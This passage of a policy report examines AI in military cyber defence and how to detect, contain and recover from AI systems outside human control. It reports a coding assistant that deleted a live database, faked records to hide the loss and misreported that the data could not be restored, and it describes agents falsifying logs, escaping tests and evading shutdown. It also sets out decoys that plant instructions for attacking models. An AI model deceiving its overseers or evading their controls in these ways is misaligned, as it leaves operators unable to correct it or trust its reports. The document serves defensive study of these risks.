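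The Pentagon's deadline for reaching its "target level" of zero trust is September 30, 2027, the end of fiscal 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told a Senate subcommittee in March that DISA had moved more than 40,000 users and 300 sites of the Pentagon's support agencies onto a common network and expected all 11 agencies to meet the deadline. But the equipment is hard to run. In November, Stanton said it "is a dream" to give a combat command a complex zero-trust system without training people to operate it and expect it to work. A wrong setting can leave a compartment open, or lock out a unit that needs its data during a fight.

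Stanton gives an example from SIPR, the secret-level network. A corps commander in battle may want to use data that nobody has checked for malware. Under the new design, the commander can accept that risk within the corps, but anything sent back to the wider secret network has to pass through a security device first. Malware that gets into one corps then shouldn't spread to the rest of the network.

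A stricter measure is to disconnect systems completely. About two-thirds of the control systems at Air Force installations, which run things like power and water, are connected to neither a base network nor the internet, according to an Air Force official quoted by the Potomac Officers Club. A remote agent can't reach these systems directly, but defenders can't monitor them remotely either. Somebody also has to carry in each software update, and malware gets in the same way.

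DISA, by contrast, is merging its separate, single-purpose secret networks into one, partly because commanders now spend months building a new network for each mission. Stanton argues that a common design gives defenders one well-understood environment to protect instead of many odd ones. However, a flaw in the common design may exist everywhere that design is used.

### The repair backlog

According to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026), Stanton warned in September 2026 that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists, had multiplied "by a factor of ten". News outlets repeated the warning widely. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which drew on a Washington Post article, described a tenfold rise across the Pentagon's own ageing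 networks. But the quotation from Stanton refers to zero-days in general, not to those in the Pentagon's networks, and includes no count or starting date.

He said the military had put off maintenance of the Pentagon's networks for three decades. He also said that AI lets attackers chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. Defenders used to fix critical flaws first and leave minor ones for later, but minor flaws can now be urgent too.

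To repair a flaw, someone must first find it and confirm that it is real. The software's maintainers then write a fix, and suppliers build it into their products. The armed force tests the new version to make sure it doesn't break anything else, then installs it on every affected machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. The company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

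Fixes have come much more slowly than discoveries. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger of Anthropic's findings in open-source software. By November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. It had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since early September.

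Anthropic (2026) gives a higher patch count on its own dashboard, which lists 5,087 flaws the company has reported in 680 projects and 629 patches it knows of. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. It adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

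The fairest comparison is probably 629 patches out of 5,087 reports, or about 12 percent, since maintainers can hardly fix flaws nobody has told them about. That is 20 times the rate VulnCheck's figures imply, but most of the reported flaws remain open. Some of them may not deserve much effort. Outside experts judged 94.2 percent of the findings they checked to be genuine, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six as low severity.

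Defenders are also losing some of the help they had in deciding which flaws to fix first. The US standards agency NIST runs a public database that adds details such as severity to reported flaws. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, NIST has given priority since April 2026 to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses. The second priority helps military networks but may not help their civilian suppliers.

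Defenders now have less time to repair flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. The longer window made sense when two people seldom found the same flaw independently. Anthropic now sees this happening more and more, so keeping a flaw secret for three months may mostly help an attacker who already knows about it.

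Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Much military equipment is also hard to update. A ship at sea can't always install an update within a month, and a change to an aircraft's software may need new safety tests. Publishing a fix increases the risk to anyone who hasn't installed it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the fix changed. Until they install the update, operators can disconnect the vulnerable component or restrict which systems can connect to it, and monitor it closely.

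### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

The researchers who defined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) grouped countermeasures against these agents into four layers. They called the list a starting point for research and did not claim to have shown that the countermeasures work.

| Layer | Aim | Examples | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Keep capable attack agents out of hostile hands for longer | Guarding AI models against theft; giving defenders access to strong models first | Mostly AI companies |
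| Defend | Leave fewer ways in | Finding and fixing flaws automatically; test attacks on one's own network; safer AI-written code | The armed force and its suppliers |
| Detect | Notice an agent at work | Shared descriptions of how agents behave; decoy systems that attract them | The armed force, with help from allies and companies |
| Disrupt | Stop an operation already under way | Cutting network connections; denying the agent computing power or money; attacking the weaknesses of its AI model | The armed force, cloud companies, banks and police |

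An armed force controls only part of this. Protecting models from theft and checking cloud customers would achieve little against China, which builds its own strong models and has its own data centres. These measures would do more against a small state or a criminal group that has to steal its model or rent its computers.

Decoys may work better against AI agents than against people, because a decoy can exploit an agent's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. In 2024, researchers at George Mason University built Mantis, a system that hides instructions in its replies to an attacking language model. In their tests, it disrupted more than 95 percent of attacks. Attackers used the same technique to misdirect the fuel convoy. Developers are training newer models to resist it, so defenders can't assume that the 2024 figure still holds.

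### How layers add up

Suppose an attacker wants to get from the internet to a secret network and has to pass a mail filter, the security software on a laptop, a zero-trust checkpoint and the guard between the two networks. Each barrier stops 90 percent of attempts. If the barriers fail independently of one another, the share of attempts that pass all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

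That sounds safe, and against a human team making ten attempts a day it might hold for years. An AI agent that makes seven attempts a minute reaches 10,000 in a day. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

Now suppose the barriers share a weakness, such as a common operating system or a single administrator password that controls them all, and that one attempt in 100 exploits it to pass all four. Each barrier still stops 90 percent of attempts, so testing the barriers individually would show no difference. But the share of attempts that get through all four rises from 0.01 percent to just over 1 percent, about a hundredfold.

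| Barriers | Attempts that get through | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four, independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| Five, independent | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Four with a shared weakness | About 1 in 100 | 64% | Practically certain |
| The same four, plus a fifth with the same weakness | About 1 in 100 | 63% | Practically certain |
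| The same four, plus a fifth without it | About 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Practically certain |

A fifth barrier from the same supplier may therefore add almost nothing, while one built differently cuts successful attacks by 90 percent. The standardisation in DISA's common design makes each barrier easier to configure and repair, so each may stop more than 90 percent of attacks, but it also makes a shared weakness more likely. Similarly, if the mail filter and the checkpoint both rely on one company's language model, a sentence that gets past the first may also get past the second.

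The calculation so far assumes that the attacker can go on trying forever. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 1 percent chance that defenders notice the attacker and shut it out for good. With four independent barriers, the attacker's chance of ever getting in drops to about 1 percent:

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01.

With the shared weakness, it is still about 50 percent. Detection helps a lot when the barriers are sound, but much less when an attacker needs only a hundred tries. Real attackers also learn from their failures and return from new addresses, so the defender's odds are worse than these formulas indicate.

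### The AICA design, step by step

The arithmetic holds only if somebody is there to notice the attack. NATO researchers proposed the autonomous intelligent cyber-defense agent (AICA) for vehicles, ships and drones that are cut off from human specialists. Kott and colleagues expect that the agent usually won't keep the enemy out, so its job starts once malware is inside.

An armoured vehicle under radio silence might have one computer for the battle map, one for the engine and other vehicle systems, and one for communications, with an agent running on each. Each agent keeps a model of how its surroundings normally work, a record of their present and past states, and knowledge of how one state tends to lead to another.

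In the first step, sensing, the agent detects a program on the battle-map computer sending commands to the engine computer, which isn't necessary for displaying the map.

The agent then assesses the state of the system by comparing its observations with its records. The program might be malware meant to stop the engine, or a diagnostic tool that a mechanic installed yesterday and forgot to remove. The agent also has to predict what will happen next, so that it can leave a harmless anomaly for later but respond immediately if the engine could fail under fire.

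Planning means working out possible responses. The agent could keep watching, block the commands, isolate the program, delete it or reinstall the computer's software from a clean copy. It might also feed the malware false information to learn what it targets. The agent then chooses a response by weighing the likely benefit against the side effects. Reinstalling the software would almost certainly remove the malware, but the crew would lose their map for several minutes.

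Suppose the agent blocks the commands. While acting, it checks that the block is in place and has had the intended effect. If the engine computer still receives strange commands, the malware must have another route, and the agent has to adjust its plan.

The agent may be able to work with other agents. Before it trusts a message from the agent on the communications computer, it has to verify that malware hasn't taken that agent over. Then the two can compare what they have seen and agree on a joint plan. If the enemy might observe their messages, each agent has to work alone.

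Finally, the agent needs to learn because malware changes quickly. Kott and colleagues describe one method, case-based reasoning, in which the agent stores each incident and looks for similar ones later. Another method uses a neural network to estimate how much each possible action will help. An enemy could exploit this learning by staging several harmless incidents to teach the agent that a certain kind of command is safe, then using that kind of command in a real attack.

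The agents have to do all of this quickly. An appendix to the design describes what they do in a hypothetical 28 seconds, barely enough time for a human specialist to open the logs.

### Authority and harm to its own side

An agent like this needs authority to delete or quarantine software without asking. Kott and colleagues allow it to take destructive actions only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it resides. They also want a remote controller, human or automated, to be able to watch the agent, redirect it and update its software whenever communications allow.

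Each of these provisions has a drawback. Restricting an agent to one computer prevents it from damaging a whole fleet, but the agent on the battle-map computer then can't clean the engine computer, even if it has identified the problem there. The remote-control channel lets commanders correct a mistake, but an enemy who broke into it would control a program with permission to delete things on every vehicle that carries it.

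The most direct danger is a false alarm. Lawrence reports that Stanton gave an example in September, in which an infantryman under fire loses the connection on a software-controlled radio because an agent somewhere in the network changed a setting that nobody understood. Stanton called that "an unacceptable risk" and said that people who don't know what an agent is doing won't be "unleashing an agent on a network for which I'm responsible". An enemy could also provoke the error by making an important program look infected so that the defender deletes it.

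Yet Stanton also says the Pentagon has to run its cyber defence with agents, because people can't keep up with attackers who use AI. He would reconcile the two by simplifying the networks until operators can see what a change will do, and by testing changes on a "digital twin", a software copy of the real network. IST-152 accepted more risk, because its agent works where nobody can check a digital twin first. Both positions make sense for their networks. A commander could let an agent block a connection for two minutes without approval, because that is easy to undo, but require a human decision before it wipes a computer that a unit depends on.

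### Training in simulated networks

Developers train agents in simulations because it is too risky to let an untrained agent practise on a working military network. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points or penalties, and learns to choose the actions that score well.

Defence researchers from the United States and its closest intelligence allies run the CAGE Challenge, a series of contests for autonomous cyber defenders. The second contest, in 2022, used a simulated network of 13 computers divided into office machines, servers and an operational section. An attacking program started on an office machine and tried to reach the operational server. On each turn, the defender could inspect a computer, remove malware, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. The defender lost 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary computer that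 the attacker fully controlled, 1 point for each server, and 10 points whenever the attacker disrupted the operational server. It also lost 1 point for restoring a machine, because that would interrupt the machine's users.

The designers use that last penalty to weight harm to the defender's own side. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns to wipe machines at the slightest suspicion. No single penalty would be right for an infantryman's radio, which might matter little in the barracks but be vital an hour later.

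A team from Cardiff University won, partly by exploiting the contest's small range of attackers. The organisers used two main attack programs, one that headed straight for the server and one that wandered through the network. Cardiff's defender worked out from the first few moves which one it faced, then switched to a strategy trained against that program. A real enemy won't be limited to two methods of attack.

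The second-place team, led by Melody Wolk, tested its own defenders under changed conditions. All of these defenders did worse on networks that differed from the one they had trained on. They also did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though it was less efficient than the ones they had trained against.

Three researchers had explained the problem a year earlier in *Network Defense Is Not a Game* (2021). Andres Molina-Markham and Ransom Winder worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and Ahmad Ridley worked at the National Security Agency. They noted that AI had beaten people at chess and Go, but the rules of those games never change. A network is more like a collection of games whose rules are partly unknown and may change over time. For example, someone may plug in a new device, an attacker may invent a new method, or a battle may begin and a server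 that defenders could previously switch off must stay on.

They still proposed training agents in simulations, but on a whole range of networks. For each range, the developers would specify the attacker's methods, the actions open to the defender and the service that the network must keep providing. An agent that does well across the range may cope with a new network inside it, and the developers can say where its competence probably ends. A buyer learns more from that than from one high score. However, someone has to guess the range in advance, and a clever enemy will look for a method outside it.

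### Trials on real software and networks

Automated repair has produced the best public results. It is closer to a game with fixed rules, since a test can show whether a flaw is gone and whether the program still runs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help on widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

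Defending a live network is harder to score. Task Force Lexington, a group of about a dozen people that Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026, runs the US Army's main trial. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the task force builds an agent for a specific job, such as network analyst or data engineer, and trains it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People review its work and retrain it, and over time they let it operate inside the Army's part of the Pentagon network. The task force has now planned a complete cyber protection team of agents, the kind of unit that hunts for intruders.

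Eubank, the command's head, said in October that none of its agents had yet strayed. He credited tight limits based on what the Army allows human operators to do, and said the command plans to relax them gradually. He gave no figures for intruders caught, false alarms or time saved, so outsiders can't tell how well the agents defend the network. Good behaviour in the first months, under close supervision and on narrow tasks, is also weak evidence of how the agents will behave with fewer limits.

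The Army is buying defensive agents too. Its Project Griffin aims to create agents that respond to attacks at machine speed. More than 100 companies applied, and the Army narrowed them to ten and then to two. Lawrence reports that Lexington is sharing its tools with Stanton's command, where they will be subject to his demand that operators understand what an agent does before it touches the network.

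### Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

The argument that AI favors attackers starts from an old asymmetry, which is that an attacker needs only one working route into an important system, while a defender has to close them all. With AI, looking for that route takes less effort and less skill. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Washington Post, in remarks repeated by Raw Story, that attackers can now combine minor flaws without being "a math genius", something that used to take an elite hacker.

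Mistakes also do less harm to attackers than to defenders. An attacking agent that crashes a server by accident may lose its owners a day's work, but a defending agent that does so damages the network it is meant to protect. This is why the Army tests its defending agents so slowly, and an enemy has less reason to wait.

Defenders also have advantages. They can examine the source code of their software, which the attacker often can't see, and can scan new code before anyone uses it. They know their network and can rearrange it. AI companies can give them strong models early, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. And because an attacker has to complete a series of steps without being noticed, defenders can stop that attack by blocking any one of them.

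Evidence from the field doesn't settle the matter. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger has been exaggerated, but it might also mean that defenders found the flaws before attackers did, which was the purpose of the project. The count also doesn't measure how often attackers exploit unpublished flaws found by their own AI.

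Time may help defenders. An old program contains a limited number of flaws, so once AI has found most of them and people have fixed them, the next search should find fewer. Reaching that point will be hard because, for now, AI is finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them.

Whether AI makes a system safer probably depends on how quickly it can be updated. An office network whose supplier installs updates overnight may end up safer than before. A missile or radio whose software takes years to update gets the drawbacks of faster discovery of vulnerabilities and few of the benefits. Armed forces own both kinds of system, often connected to each other, and they rely on water and power companies that have struggled to keep up with even ordinary security advice.

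### Building attackers in order to defend

The CAGE results suggest that defenders could benefit from building attacking agents. A defending agent trained against two fixed programs learns to beat those two, whereas an opponent that also learns would keep finding new ways to win. An attacking agent could also search the armed force's own network for chains of minor flaws before an enemy does. Human defenders who have watched such an agent at work will also be better at recognizing one in their logs.

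The objection is that an AI attacker capable enough to train defenders could also be used in war. Somebody could steal it, or it could escape, as OpenAI's models did when they reached Hugging Face. An agency that uses the same agents for defence and spying also has a conflict of interest, because it will be tempted to keep the most useful flaws secret for its own operations, which leaves its own networks open to anyone else who finds them.

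The armed force can avoid some of the danger by keeping the attacking agent on an isolated copy of its network, limiting it to the methods the exercise needs, and passing on every flaw it finds for repair. The copy needs almost as much protection as the original, because anyone who stole an accurate digital twin of a secret network would learn how that network is laid out.

ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's programme for attacking agents, is harder to justify as a defence because its agents are meant to run on other people's networks. The argument for it is deterrence. Stanton told the Senate that defenders should hold contact with an intruder long enough to "counter-strike and impose cost". That may discourage a government that fears losing its own systems, if the defenders identify the right one, but it doesn't repair the flaw that let the intruder in.

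## Detecting and stopping AI that is out of human control

When operators can no longer direct an AI system, they have to notice the problem, work out what has gone wrong, find out whether a state is responsible, contain the system and repair the damage. No armed force has publicly described doing all of this. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written much about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, civilian accidents, one series of crisis exercises and a few studies, nearly all of them American.

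### Warning signs

During the Cold War, intelligence analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops, and then watched for it. They called each item an indicator and any evidence of it an indication. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI and proposes seven indicators. Most of the traces in the table come from that paper, and the last column covers what the defenders of a military network could see.

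| Indicator | What the AI does | Possible traces | Visible on a military network? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, computing power or human help beyond its permissions | Odd connections, unusual permission requests, data leaving the network | Yes; zero-trust checkpoints log each request |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Altered shutdown scripts, hidden errors, old behaviour returning after an update | Partly; logs can show changed scripts and unexpected restarts |
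| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe, or changes itself | Changes to the model that nobody logged | Yes, if the model is on military computers; hardly, if a supplier hosts it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues a wrong goal that worked in training | Poor results in new conditions | Only if somebody checks the results against reality |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different users | Sometimes, if staff compare answers |
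| Manipulation | Exploits susceptible people or weak oversight, or works with other AIs to escape controls | Unusual approaches to particular staff, messages between agents | Messages between agents, yes; persuasion, only if staff report it |
| Scheming | Secretly pursues its own aim while appearing to cooperate | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented explanations | Rarely |

Defenders can detect an AI's attempts to gain access much more easily than its motives. An AI that gives slightly wrong advice within its permissions may leave no trace.

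Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a civilian case from 2025 in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the loss, and wrongly told its operators that they couldn't restore the data. Logs kept independently of the assistant could have exposed the deletion.

Logs used to monitor an AI have to be stored where it can't alter them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while giving its owner falsified logs, so the owner's monitoring detects nothing. A military network could send its logs to a separate machine through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. An agent on the network couldn't rewrite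 old entries, although it might still create false new ones.

False alarms are another difficulty. With 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 each day would produce 100 false alarms, and a single real case could easily get lost among them. The seven indicators are also broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure computer code as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, and they cite research that found security flaws in about 12 percent of 7,700 AI-written files. By that standard, a large network would show signs of goal misgeneralisation every day.

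They also propose six warning levels, from 0 (no indications anywhere) to 5 (control has failed and corrective measures don't work). At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, at least three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The database deletion fits level 2 because it was an isolated incident, but it also showed three indicators, concealment and harm, which are signs of level 4. A commander deciding whether to disconnect a headquarters needs a clearer threshold.

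The authors take no position on the current level, but warn that by level 4 an AI may already be in use at scale and may act faster than people can respond. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argued that AI companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents broke out of tests that summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control still lagged behind what AI could do.

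### Diagnosis

After an alarm, defenders need to know whether they are dealing with one faulty system or many copies. They can switch off the original and see whether the activity stops. If it continues, the AI may have copied itself, or it may have left behind an ordinary program that runs without it. A large model needs powerful chips, so a copy should cause an unexplained load on the machines that have them. The intruder may also be a small program that queries a model elsewhere, like the malware Ukraine reported in 2025. In that case, cutting the outside connection removes most of its abilities.

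Defenders would learn more by capturing a copy of the AI and studying it on an isolated machine. AI companies employ most of the people who could do this. The government would therefore need these companies' help within hours, and it may be fighting one of them, such as Anthropic, in court.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation and is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

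In the first turn, the committee learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

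Participants in the first turn wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that would require the United States to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. A terrorist attack might call for a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks, and it could hardly mobilise against China while asking for close technical cooperation. The table extends their reasoning to what happens if the committee misidentifies the attacker.

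| Response | If China ordered the attack | If terrorists carried it out | If nobody controls the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobilise forces near Taiwan | May deter further attacks | Antagonises a possible partner | Destroys the cooperation needed for containment and may start a war |
| Lock down networks jointly with China | Shows the attacker what the defenders know | Helps to build a coalition | Offers the best chance of slowing the AI |
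| Protect command systems and isolate suspect data centres | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Participants called measures like those in the last row "no-regret" options, because they make sense whoever is responsible. They also wanted plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive responses and preventive steps that would themselves be disruptive.

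A government in this position could look for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations. An attack timed to help a Chinese military operation would point to China. Damage to China's own systems would make a deliberate Chinese attack less likely, but it would also fit an agent that China had built and then lost control of. That may be the hardest case, because China would be best able to explain how the agent works but would have a strong reason to deny building it. Identifying the model inside the agent wouldn't settle who was responsible either, since anyone can download some capable models and thieves may steal others.

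After learning in the second turn that no state was in control, participants in all four runs wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted China's cooperation and recommended setting up a back channel with Beijing before any crisis. But they worried that China or another state might exploit the chaos, so they asked for ways to deter that. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

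The exercise is good evidence of how much attribution matters to a decision, but weaker evidence of what a real committee would do. RAND's figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues report common themes rather than each group's final recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the organisers also told participants who was responsible for the attacks. A real committee might never get such a clear answer, or might get it only after ordering a response to the wrong attacker.

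### Isolating one system

Containment is easiest when the AI runs on one known machine. Defenders disconnect the machine and cancel every account the AI has used, preferably at the same moment, because an agent that loses one account may switch to another. If there is time, they copy the machine's memory before turning it off, since the memory may show what the agent was doing. An air-gapped network is already separated from other networks, so defenders can concentrate on what people have carried in and out.

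If the AI has spread to commercial data centres, more people have to agree to act. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in six steps, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the organisation using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
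| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building's computers | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| Force others to cut the network links | Internet and data centre companies | One missed link is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the computers running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

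Cutting power to a data centre, the last step in stopping an AI, is much less dependable than it sounds. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. If a company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. In two recent incidents, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

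An armed force has fewer legal obstacles on its own bases, where a commander can order staff to turn the machines off, but it doesn't have that authority over a supplier's data centre. A capable AI might also block the order by deceiving the people in charge or taking over the system that carries their instructions. Colgan and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that several failures are unlikely to happen at once, since a hostile AI would try to cause them together. They add that cutting power is unlikely to work if the AI can move to other computers faster than officials can find it.

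### Three global measures

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three measures that might have a global effect and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would usually be better if the targets were known. He doesn't put a probability on any of the three.

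**Hunter-killer AI** would spread from computer to computer, find copies of the rogue AI and remove them. A cruder version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. He considers these tools more likely to work than shutting down the internet or setting off nuclear weapons, but they are highly speculative. They would also do less direct damage, unless people lost control of them and then had to fight two rogue systems.

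A hunter-killer has to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI and still obey people. Vermeer doubts that one system can do both, because the restrictions that keep it obedient may also make it lose. The hunter-killer's main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. The plan therefore assumes that more computing power makes an AI more capable, and that the rogue AI isn't so clever that the extra power makes no difference. It also assumes that the rogue AI hasn't fixed the security flaws the hunter-killer would use to get in.

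**Shutting down the internet.** Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. Disrupting the traffic system would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States. The directory is a more practical target because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep their own copies of directory entries, so most lookups would keep working for about a day.

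Physical disconnection would be harder to get around, but there are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks cutting all connections in time would be impossible, although disabling a few major sites could greatly slow traffic. Any long shutdown would also hurt people, because payments, public safety and industrial control systems depend on the internet.

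All these methods assume that the AI needs the internet to spread or to coordinate its copies, and that it can't find another route. That is doubtful for a very capable system. For instance, an AI doesn't need website names if it has stored the numerical addresses. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from each infected system without using the internet to organise the work.

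**A high-altitude nuclear pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Near the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up about 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth. Large data centres may therefore protect their computers quite well, although the pulse could still damage the power grid that supplies them.

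Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

150,000,000 × 0.1 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The attackers would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might fire back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be workable. Using it assumes that the AI depends on unprotected electronics and would suffer more from losing them than humanity would. That assumption is weak for a military network, because the Pentagon has had a standard for shielding its most urgent command facilities against such pulses since the 1990s. An AI inside one of those facilities might survive a pulse that disabled the hospitals outside.

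Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown next and the pulse as a last resort. However, the measures could interfere with one another. A hunter-killer that spreads over the internet can't reach new machines after a shutdown, and the pulse might destroy the data centres the hunter-killer runs on. He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work, so countries need to prepare joint responses and put most of their effort into prevention.

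### Fighting with the network switched off

Armed forces rely on some of the networks they might have to shut down, and how much they would lose depends on the method. Disabling the internet's domain name system would do little direct harm to a classified network that runs its own, but cutting cables could harm it badly, because encrypted military traffic may share cables with civilian traffic. Cutting cables is therefore both the hardest method for an AI to get around and the most likely to cut off commanders. Any of these methods could disrupt the civilian companies that supply bases.

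A commander in the middle of a war would have to weigh the risk of giving the AI more time to spread against the risk that the human enemy takes advantage while the network is down. A global shutdown could also cut links that other nuclear powers use for warning, so their governments would need an explanation beforehand, over a channel the AI couldn't imitate.

Defenders may not need to cut every connection. Suppose an AI has infected 1,000 machines. Each hour it infects half as many again, and defenders then clean 30 percent of the total. After one hour the number of infected machines is

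1,000 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 1,050.

At that rate, about 3,200 machines are infected after a day. If defenders close enough links to halve the rate of new infections, the first hour's result becomes

1,000 × 1.25 × 0.7 = 875,

and after a day only about 40 infected machines remain. These numbers are invented, and a real AI could hide copies or change its methods. But they show why a partial shutdown can be enough, if defenders can clean machines faster than the AI infects new ones.

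A force can make this choice less painful by deciding in peacetime which connections it would close first and by practising without them. Tactical units already expect enemy jamming to cut their links. A headquarters that plans operations through Maven may have much less practice at working without connections. Participants in one run of the RAND exercise pointed out that the AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the government would need a separate, trusted means of communication to give any orders.

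### Recovery

After containment, defenders rebuild infected machines from clean backups and replace every password and key the AI might have seen. The backups must date from before the AI arrived, which may mean losing weeks of work if the AI stayed hidden for long. If the cause was misalignment, reinstalling the same model brings back the fault. Reconnecting machines a few at a time, with close monitoring, limits the damage if a hidden copy becomes active. Defenders can't prove that no copy has survived, so somebody has to decide when the remaining risk is acceptable.

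Participants in the RAND exercise also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, because they expected the AI to have damaged some civilian systems beyond repair. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that the ability to recover is a national advantage as well as a safety measure. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson thinks that if damaging AI incidents become common, a country that adopts advanced AI later but recovers better may overtake one that adopted it first.

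### Who should prepare

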